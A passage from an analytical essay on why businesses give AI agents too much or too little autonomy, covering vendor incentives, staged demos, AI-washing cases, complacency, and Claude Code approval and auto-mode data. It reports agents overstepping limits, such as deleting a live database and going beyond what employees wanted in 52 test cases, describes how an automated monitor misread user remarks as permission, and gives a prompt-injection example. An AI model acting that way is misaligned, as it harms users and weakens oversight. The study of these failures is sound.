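The gaps were widest in the products a retailer would be most likely to buy. Among agents for business workflows, 66% of the safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Vendors of business products tended to treat safety as data security, for which they held certificates. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its agent platform, but gave no methods or results. Even with a full account of that test, the retailer would not know how often an agent pays the wrong amount.

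Staufer and colleagues see selective reporting here, because some developers publish capability scores but no safety evaluations. But the gap looks modest in their own counts. Nine agents had published capability benchmarks and five had published internal safety results, so most developers published neither. The index also relies on public documents and correspondence with developers rather than tests of the agents. A vendor may test thoroughly and share the results only with customers who ask. Still, the index shows that buyers usually could not compare agents' safety from public information.

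The differences in disclosure among developers fit Akerlof's remark about brand names. The large AI companies disclosed the most, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Moonshot AI, two much smaller developers, had information in one field each. A company that hopes to sell to the same customers for years has more to lose from a bad surprise, though large companies also have more staff to write documentation.

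### Prices and default settings

The way a vendor charges can give it a direct interest in autonomy. Suppose the refund agent's vendor charges 50 cents for each refund the agent handles. At 200 refunds a day it earns $100, and it earns the same for a wrong refund as for a right one. If the retailer sends half the cases to a clerk out of caution, the vendor's income halves. A vendor that charged for each clerk using the software would have the opposite interest, since it would lose money when the retailer no longer needed clerks. One that charged only for refunds still undisputed after 30 days would bear part of the cost of errors.

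Default settings matter because buyers often keep them and because they affect how an agent comes across in a trial. A retailer that tries two agents for an afternoon will notice every time the cautious one stops to ask permission, but it probably won't see the one bad payment in a thousand that asking would have prevented. The cautious vendor therefore loses sales because of its prompts and gets little credit for the accidents they prevent.

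Not all vendors have responded by removing the prompts. Staufer and colleagues found that command-line coding agents asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands, while several browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in once a task had started. HubSpot's platform required approval by default, but agents triggered by an event, such as a database change, could run in the background without it. On six business platforms, deployed agents often ran with no human involvement during the task.

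On such platforms the customer also sets most of the limits. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling tools for building agents generally offered safeguards as optional modules and said little about built-in protection. Optional modules suit a vendor that can't foresee every use. But a retailer in a hurry can leave them out, and the vendor can fairly say that it offered them.

### Staged demonstrations

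If buyers pay for what they can see, vendors have a reason to improve that. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself through Californian streets. The caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who later ran the company's driver-assistance software, testified in 2022 that the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what it was selling. He said the car had followed a route mapped in advance using technology customers did not have. Drivers had taken control during test runs, he said, and one car had hit a fence while trying to park.

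In December 2023, Google released a video that appeared to show its Gemini model talking aloud about drawings and objects as a person moved them around. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, as it soon acknowledged. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, with a video of it completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. The following month, the software developer Carl Brown argued in a video that Devin had not done what the client asked for, and that some of the errors it was shown fixing were in code it had written itself.

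The electric-truck maker Nikola went further. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that a Nikola truck seen driving along a road in a promotional video was rolling downhill, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nikola paid a $125 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

All four companies were seeking money or attention when they released these videos, so the episodes support the claim that commercial pressure shapes demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that commercial pressure alone would cause an early handover. A staged video causes harm by changing what people believe, which is how the first view says the handover happens. The two views overlap here because a vendor seeking money leads the buyer to misjudge reliability.

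### False claims in court

In recent US cases, some sellers have been accused of exaggerating what their software could do. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping site without human help. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand.

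Prosecutors also allege that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees to keep the figure secret. According to Quinn Emanuel, the government alleges that he also had investors' orders moved to the front of the queue so that the service would look seamless to them. On that account, an investor who tried the app was watching a demonstration without knowing it. Saniger raised more than $40 million. He has pleaded not guilty, and in June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first over claims about AI to head for trial instead of settling.

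Unlike Nate, whose alleged victims were investors, Air AI sold to people who meant to use its product. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued Air AI over an AI telephone agent that the company said could replace sales staff. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes a marketing video in which the company said the agent "requires zero management". The FTC alleged that the agent often could not place calls, take down an email address or answer questions accurately. Air AI charged for the agent by the minute, on top of licences that cost up to $100,000.

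One customer spent months preparing a test agent to answer a building company's questions about floor plans. The agent read out parts of the script that it was supposed to keep silent, hung up on people and invented answers, so the customer decided not to show it to the company. His test was in effect a small pilot, but it revealed these faults only after he had paid for the licence.

Air AI also offered a guarantee, which is Akerlof's first remedy. It promised a full refund to customers who didn't earn back a multiple of their money, and salespeople stressed the promise to anyone who hesitated. According to the FTC, the company rarely paid. In August 2024 one of the owners told customers waiting for refunds that the company had run out of cash, but the company kept selling licences. A guarantee moves risk to the seller only if the seller can pay, and a buyer may find that as hard to check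 as the agent's reliability.

The penalty was small in practice. The FTC put Air AI's takings at roughly $19 million. In a settlement dated 24 March 2026 (MLex, *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices*, 2026), the company and its owners accepted an $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities. But the FTC suspended most of the judgment because they could not pay, and asked for $50,000, about a quarter of one percent of the takings.

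Later cases vary in how much they concern what AI can do. In August 2026 the FTC finalized its orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000 (FTC, 2026). The firms had told advertisers that their AI service could pick out relevant conversations overheard by smart devices. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports the agency's view that the service would have been illegal even if it had worked.

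Other cases involve AI companies but concern ordinary financial claims. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the indictment of two former iLearningEngines executives over the company's finances. *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (SEC, 2026) sets out the SEC's action against a start-up that ran a marketplace for AI products, over its revenue forecasts, valuations and a nonexistent waiting list.

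The FTC has also turned to the leading developers. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). The subpoenas each run to more than 50 pages and ask for marketing materials and internal documents (International Business Times, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but comparing the marketing materials with the internal documents could show whether the companies knew more about their models' failures than they told customers, which is the asymmetry Akerlof's argument requires.

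Court cases are a poor guide to how common deception is, since regulators choose the worst conduct they can prove. In *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper counts Air AI as the FTC's twelfth case over exaggerated AI claims since 2024. Seven of the twelve involved business opportunities or coaching, whose buyers are not much like a company's purchasing department. DLA Piper also thought Air AI might be the first consumer-protection case about the marketing of agents, so there is little enforcement history to generalize from.

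### Companies that require staff to use AI

Among buyers, the clearest sign of pressure is that some employers now require their staff to use AI. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop platform Shopify, told employees in April 2025 that using AI was a basic expectation of everyone. Teams asking for more people first had to show why AI could not do the work, and performance reviews began to include questions about AI use. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that August that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for failing to do so. Meta told staff in late 2025 that their 2026 reviews would assess what they achieved with AI. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the consultancy Accenture was tracking how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools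 and would consider this in promotions. Amazon reportedly set a target for how many of its developers should use AI each week.

A login count measures use but not the quality of the work. Shopify's hiring rule probably creates more pressure to give agents autonomy, even though it doesn't mention autonomy. If the retailer had such a rule and refunds doubled before Christmas, the head of customer service would have to argue that the agent couldn't do the job before hiring a second clerk, and it would be easier to drop the approval prompts.

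Executives may also gain from adoption itself. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) summarizes for managers Ping Wang's research on what happened to companies that followed such fashions. Wang's team studied 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. They counted how often the press mentioned each company alongside one of eight once-fashionable technologies, such as e-commerce and customer-relationship software, and used an annual survey to find how much each company had budgeted for these technologies. They then compared these figures with the company's later reputation, its chief executive's pay and its financial performance.

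| | Reputation, next year | Chief executive's pay, next year | Company performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more press mentions alongside a fashionable technology | 0.52% higher | about 0.27% higher | No difference |
| $1 million more invested in one | 0.66 points higher on a ten-point scale | about $45,000 higher | Lower the next year, higher by the third |

The company's reputation rose with press mentions even if it had not invested in the technology. Chief executives' extra pay followed investment, however the company performed. They were therefore better paid in the year performance dipped, two years before the gains arrived, which is close to the pattern this view describes.

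The effect of investment on reputation can't continue at that rate, because $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. The study is also observational, so ambition may explain why some companies attract the press, pay their executives well and buy new software. The technologies it covered were databases and business systems, most of which could not act on their own.

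Wang's results also support a good argument against this view. Companies that invested in fashionable technology did better by the third year, and most of the technologies became a normal part of how they worked. An executive who adopted early to look good may still have helped the company. Wang advises companies to take such fashions seriously.

### Why incentives might not lead to early autonomy

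Vendors lose customers after public failures, and a large vendor has many future sales at stake. This pressure can work quickly, as when Replit announced new safeguards within days of its coding agent deleting a customer's live database in 2025. It works best when failures are visible and customers can tell whose product caused them, as they can with a deleted database. It may be weaker when an agent underpays one refund in fifty, since the retailer has to audit its refunds to find out. So reputation gives vendors a stronger reason to prevent spectacular failures than small, frequent ones.

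A rule that staff must use AI does not give agents production access either. Employees can meet a weekly target by asking a chatbot to summarize a meeting, and a developer can use a coding agent every day on a test copy of the system. Such a rule may require only the first of the four grants of autonomy, permission to read, and only for a few documents. The mandates show only that executives want staff to use AI. To connect them to premature autonomy, someone would have to show that companies with stricter usage targets also give their agents wider permissions or remove prompts sooner.

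Wang's finding about press mentions supports this reply, because it implies that executives have a stronger incentive to appear to adopt agents than to hand anything over to them. If a company's reputation improves when newspapers merely associate it with a fashionable technology, its executives can announce an agent, receive the praise and leave the agent in a test system.

Companies can also change the incentives. The retailer could delay the manager's bonus by two years and deduct the cost of wrong refunds, which would bring c closer to b. A contract that made the vendor reimburse mistaken payments would change the vendor's incentives in a similar way, provided the vendor had the money.

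### Separating incentives from mistaken beliefs

Many facts fit both this view and the view that demonstrations mislead people. A manager who drops the prompts after an impressive demonstration may have been convinced by it, or may have wanted the savings and welcomed an excuse.

An experiment could separate the effects of mistaken beliefs and incentives by changing what managers know without changing what they gain. Every manager would watch the same demonstration, and half would also receive a log of several hundred ordinary runs, including failures. If those managers kept many more approval prompts than the others, mistaken beliefs must have caused much of the handover. If the log made no difference, incentives would be the better explanation, as long as the managers had read and understood it. A second trial could give everyone the log and vary who pays for failures. The incentive view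 predicts that managers whose own departments pay would keep more prompts.

Company records could provide an easier test. Some organizations must have run a pilot that went badly and then had to decide what the agent would be allowed to do. If demonstrations drive the handover, a bad pilot should usually stop it, because the manager now has better information. If money does, some organizations will go ahead anyway, particularly those that had already cut the clerk's salary from next year's budget.

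## The view that trust grows too far through daily use

On this view, a retailer that is cautious when it connects a refund agent can still give it too much autonomy within a year, even if neither the vendor's presentation nor the manager's bonus influences the decision. For example, a clerk might read every draft refund in January and only skim them by March, and in June the manager might turn off prompts that the clerk no longer reads. Retailers grant the most important autonomy long after the demonstration, because each safeguard looks unnecessary when days pass without problems.

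Days without a failure, like clean runs, are weak evidence about how often rare failures occur. An agent with a 10% chance of a serious failure each year has about a 97% chance of getting through 90 days without one, compared with 99.8% for an agent with a 1% annual chance. Even over five years, the less reliable agent has a 59% chance of avoiding a serious failure.

The retailer's own records can mislead it too. Suppose the agent gets a share e of refunds wrong, and the clerk catches a share d of those. The manager can't see e. The monthly report contains only the share that the clerk overrules:

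r = d × e

If the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, it makes 60 mistakes in a 30-day month. A clerk who catches half of them overrules the agent 30 times. A few months later, the same clerk catches only one in ten and overrules it six times. The agent has not improved, but corrections have dropped by 80%, and the manager may cite that drop as the reason to remove the prompts. Complaints reveal some of the errors the clerk misses, though customers who receive too little money are more likely to write in than those who receive too much. The careful retailer that kept its prompts for 90 days and counted the overrules should also have rechecked a sample of approved refunds before treating a low count as a good sign.

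### Normalization of deviance

A whole organization can relax in this way while everyone in it follows the rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. People in an organization come to treat a departure from its safety standards as normal because no disaster has followed.

Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. NASA's engineers had found problems with the rings since the late 1970s, and each time they found the cause and made a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the rings as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Engineers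 warned about the cold before the last flight but lacked enough data to persuade the managers. Vaughan told Astronomy magazine that the pattern continued until accepting the failure was "normal and routine for them", although staff had followed every procedure.

The standard moved because reviewers compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original design. A retailer could do the same if it dropped the prompts for refunds below $50 in May, raised the limit to $100 in June, and removed it in August. Each change would be small compared with the last one, and nobody would compare the August policy with January's.

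*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes and endorses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it isn't, and gradually skip human oversight because "it worked last time". He is especially worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a customer's complaint could include a fake note from a supervisor authorizing a $900 refund. If six months pass without such a theft, the agent may be resisting these tricks, or it may be that nobody has tried an effective one yet.

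The comparison with NASA is weaker than it seems. NASA's engineers saw damaged O-rings and explained the damage away, whereas a retailer that has seen nothing go wrong has no warning to ignore. The parallel would be closer if a clerk found a refund sent to an expired card, and the manager stopped the error by adding a line to the agent's instructions. Other errors would then appear and be corrected the same way, and after a year everyone would regard weekly corrections as routine maintenance.

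Vaughan also started from a disaster, so her account shows how a series of reasonable-looking decisions can add up to a premature grant of autonomy, but not how common that is.

### Automation complacency

Normalization changes what an organization officially accepts. People can also become less attentive while the official rule stays the same. Automation complacency is the tendency to watch an automated system less closely than it needs because it has been working well.

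Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated this effect in 1993 with a flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were missing many more of its failures than the others were. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, volunteers did well with either system. So a clerk who approves refunds between phone calls is more likely to miss an agent's mistakes than one who does nothing else, and an agent that behaves the same way every day may make the problem worse.

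Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. They draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get at the work they must take over when it fails. A clerk who has not calculated a partial refund for a year, for example, will be bad at checking the agent's calculations. People may not notice that their skills have declined. MITRE's *The Cult of AI* cites driving studies in which attention to the road fell as automation increased, and others in which drivers overestimated how quickly they would react to a rare event.

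Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that developers who train agents on users' approvals could teach the agents to write confident summaries that tired people approve with little scrutiny. They present this as a risk and have not shown that it happens.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

The most detailed figures on how people respond to approval prompts come from Claude Code, whose default until August 2026 was to ask before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of the prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Growing habit could explain the rise, but so could better models or a different way of counting.

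Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Some 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

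The rules were broader than they look. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so a rule allowing Python covers almost anything the user could do. Someone might write such a rule because the agent keeps asking before it runs a test. These rules are the best evidence in the figures for this view, since they suggest that people gave agents very wide permissions to avoid a small daily annoyance, perhaps without realizing how wide they were.

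These patterns have other possible explanations. A rule stays in a settings file until somebody deletes it, so the share of users who have one tends to rise even if nobody is becoming less careful. Bypassing the checks can also be sensible in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent cannot damage anything important, and Anthropic does not report how many of the bypassed sessions ran in one. The shift toward automatic approval as users gain experience could mean that they have come to trust Claude Code too much or that they have learned when to trust it.

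### The experiment with 1,053 testers

An approval rate can't show whether people are reading the prompts. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will still approve 99.9% of actions. The number of dangerous actions a reviewer catches matters more, and Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor.

The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting of Claude Code in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it considers harmful.

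The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer after the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, a poor result for human review, at least by reviewers like these.

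The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. If the retailer's clerk got worse by the same proportion, the clerk would overrule the agent about 70% less often, even if the agent had not changed.

Complacency would produce this drop, but the drop accounts for only a small part of the failure. Even at the start, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Perhaps they had picked up the habit of clicking "approve" in earlier jobs, did not recognize the danger, or cared little about someone else's test system. The experiment is therefore better evidence that approval prompts are a weak safeguard from the start than that they become weak with use. Some of the decline could also come from differences between testers, because those who click through quickly may reach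 their fiftieth prompt more often than careful readers do.

Developers guarding their own company's database might do better than 13.6%, or worse after a year of seeing the same prompts. The comparison also depends on how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, since a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4%.

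The same earlier test included 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, an employee might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check would treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that for people who review every action carefully, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression".

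### Flagged sessions and the new default

Anthropic also examined harm in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of seven out of ten meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

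The comparison was not randomized, because users or their employers had chosen the mode. Those who chose auto mode may have had different projects, better backups or more experience. Auto mode might also have looked worse than it was, because its sessions can run longer, leaving more time for something to go wrong.

Measuring harm only among flagged sessions could also make auto mode look safer than manual mode when it isn't. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which ended in serious harm, and the safety system flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among them would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, because it also picked up many in which the check had blocked something, the rate would be 2.4%. Anthropic does not give the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so its figures can't rule this out. A study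 could avoid the problem by assigning users to a mode at random and counting harm across all their sessions.

Anthropic used these results to justify changing a default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. The company had a commercial reason to want this result, since agents that don't stop to ask get more done. It reports that auto mode users at business customers submit about 25% more code changes, but that comparison wasn't randomized either. Still, it published enough detail for outsiders to see the weaknesses, and it continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

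The new default added an automated check for users who had been approving every prompt unread, since their agents were already acting alone. Users who did read the prompts lost that chance to review actions themselves, so the quality of the automated check matters a good deal to them.

### Whether experience corrects misjudgments

This view would be much weaker if daily use taught people how well a tool works. An experiment from early 2025 suggests that people can be slow to learn this. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time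 by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Their estimate had moved four percentage points toward the truth and was still off by 39 points.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that its data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to work without AI. Ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI,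 so METR thought the true gain was probably larger.

More recent work also points to real gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November 2026 pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This result compares two AI models, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes a METR assessment that found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

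People may still misjudge how large the gains are. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more value they produced were 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR knew of no study besides its 2025 trial that had compared people's estimates with measured results for the same work, so nobody can say whether the gap has closed. Misjudging speed also differs from misjudging danger, since a developer who is wrong about the hours an agent saves might still notice when it is about to delete something.

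### The reply that habit can be learning

It is reasonable to stop reading the approval prompt for a test command after watching an agent run it 300 times. Critics of this view can therefore interpret the figures as evidence that people use their attention well. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A bad plan can waste an afternoon, while most single actions are harmless and developers can usually undo a change to a file.

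The difference between 39% and 3% shows that users still pay some attention, but it's less clear that they are watching for danger. People reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another design or having described the task badly, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were unsafe. The testers' results also count against the reply, because a reviewer who skims safe prompts and stops at dangerous ones would have caught far more than 13.6%.

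Reading the plan protects a user only if the agent keeps to it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the 52 cases from Anthropic's earlier test, the danger came from actions that went beyond what the employee had wanted. Someone who approved a plan to tidy up old files would not have known that the agent would also delete a colleague's work.

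Mitchell and colleagues also consider the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorize an action in the middle of a long task. This makes learning harder but still possible, especially when mistakes are frequent and easy to see. If the agent gets a gift card wrong every morning, the clerk will soon learn that it struggles with them, but routine work will not teach the clerk about a failure that happens once in three years.

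There is better evidence that scrutiny moves to a later stage. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare how work changed at firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. A developer who approves each small step and then reads the finished code closely may be using the time sensibly, as long as the agent's work takes effect only after the review.

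## The view that agents are given autonomy too slowly

Checking an agent's work costs money even when the agent is right. People who hold the fourth view think that organizations pay for unnecessary checks far more often than they are harmed by giving an agent too much freedom. They argue that premature autonomy gets more attention because a deleted database makes the news, while nobody investigates a refund that reached a customer two days later than necessary.

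The retailer's refunds show how expensive caution can be. Suppose the clerk needs 30 seconds to check a draft refund, which costs about 21 cents at $25 an hour. The agent gets one refund in a thousand wrong, an average mistake costs $40, and the clerk catches half of them. Checking is worth its cost only if

d × e × m > c

where e is the share of refunds the agent gets wrong, d is the share of those mistakes the clerk catches, m is the loss from one mistake and c is the cost of one check. Here the left side is 2 cents, so the retailer spends about $15,200 a year to prevent losses of about $1,500. The check would pay for itself only if the agent got more than about 1% of refunds wrong. By the rule of three, about 290 carefully audited refunds without a mistake would rule that out with 95% confidence, and the retailer handles that many in a day and a half.

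The possibility of a rare disaster changes the answer. If the clerk had an even chance of stopping a weekend of double payments that would cost $1 million, checking would be worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of such a weekend was above about 2.7%. The retailer would need more than a century without one to show that the chance was lower. No realistic delay would settle the question, which also counts against waiting. The retailer would do better to cap what the agent can pay out in an hour and stop checking kettles. An even chance probably overstates the clerk's chance of catching the problem anyway, given that the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

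### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined three kinds of error in automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is relying on it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the machine, leaving them with whatever work the machine doesn't do.

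The retailer could make all three mistakes. A clerk who approves a $900 refund just because the agent drafted it is misusing the agent. Still recalculating every refund by hand after a year without a discrepancy is disuse. A manager who leaves the clerk with nothing to do but click "approve" 200 times a day is abusing automation, which Parasuraman and Riley say can promote both other errors. A bored clerk may stop reading the drafts, or may resent the agent and reject good ones.

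*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, summarizes earlier work as showing that operators often both disuse and misuse automation. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them, while the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system until the ship ran aground. These cases don't establish which error is more common.

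Disuse of one machine can also give another too much autonomy. Suppose the retailer adds an automatic check that flags 20 refunds a day, only one of which is wrong. After a month of 19 false alarms a day, the clerk switches the check off, and the agent now acts with less supervision than before.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

The most direct evidence that agents could handle more autonomy is Anthropic's February 2026 study, in which it found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard and 0.8% looked irreversible. Those figures came from its public API, where Anthropic can see thousands of customers' agents but only one action at a time. Its findings on automatic approval, interruptions and running times came from Claude Code, where it can follow whole sessions but sees mostly software work.

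The small share of irreversible actions supports the case for fewer prompts, but that share is measured per action, not per job. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 50 tool calls on a job would have about a 33% chance of taking at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending emails to customers, where it makes sense to keep prompts.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

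This is a reasonable interpretation, and it suggests that some users who drop the prompts are still supervising. But the sample for these two trends includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. The 40% figure is therefore for very heavy users, who may have been more comfortable with automation from the start. The interruptions are also weak evidence that users were watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't report how many interruptions stopped something harmful, and it notes that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks.

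Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. An agent that asks when it is unsure needs less supervision, provided it asks at the right moments. Anthropic says it cannot confirm from its data that Claude does.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic infers from these data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of the evidence is how long Claude Code works before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth. If better models alone had caused it, it should have jumped with each new model, so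 the smooth growth suggests that people were gradually making use of abilities that existing models already had.

However, Anthropic also lists more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible causes, and a longer turn doesn't show that the work was good. Its figures for its own staff are more helpful. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. If it judged correctly, the staff gave up some control without getting worse results, at least on average. This is evidence that they didn't grant autonomy too early, but it doesn't show how much more they could have granted, because the models were also improving.

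METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with 50% success, software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cites this estimate alongside a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but says the two figures are "not directly comparable". METR's figure is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. METR also tested the model in an idealized setting, with no human interaction and no real consequences.

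The gap could disappear if both figures were in the same units. In 42 minutes, an agent working at human speed would do 42 minutes of human work, far less than METR's five hours. An agent working ten times as fast would do seven hours of human work, so those users would already be delegating more than METR's figure. Most turns are far shorter, but many requests are small, and a developer whose agent stops after 45 seconds isn't showing distrust if the request was for a one-line fix.

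Even with matching units, a 50% success rate would not show that anyone can safely leave the agent alone. It means that the agent fails half of the five-hour tasks. To see how much shorter the tasks must be for higher success rates, suppose the agent's chance of failing is the same in every minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of length t, in hours, is then

P(t) = 0.5^(t/5)

and the longest task it can do at a required success rate P is

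t = 5 × ln P / ln 0.5

| Success rate the work requires | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 26 seconds |

Real agents may not follow this curve, but any employer who needs 99% success should expect a limit far shorter than five hours. The success rate also does not measure how bad the failures are.

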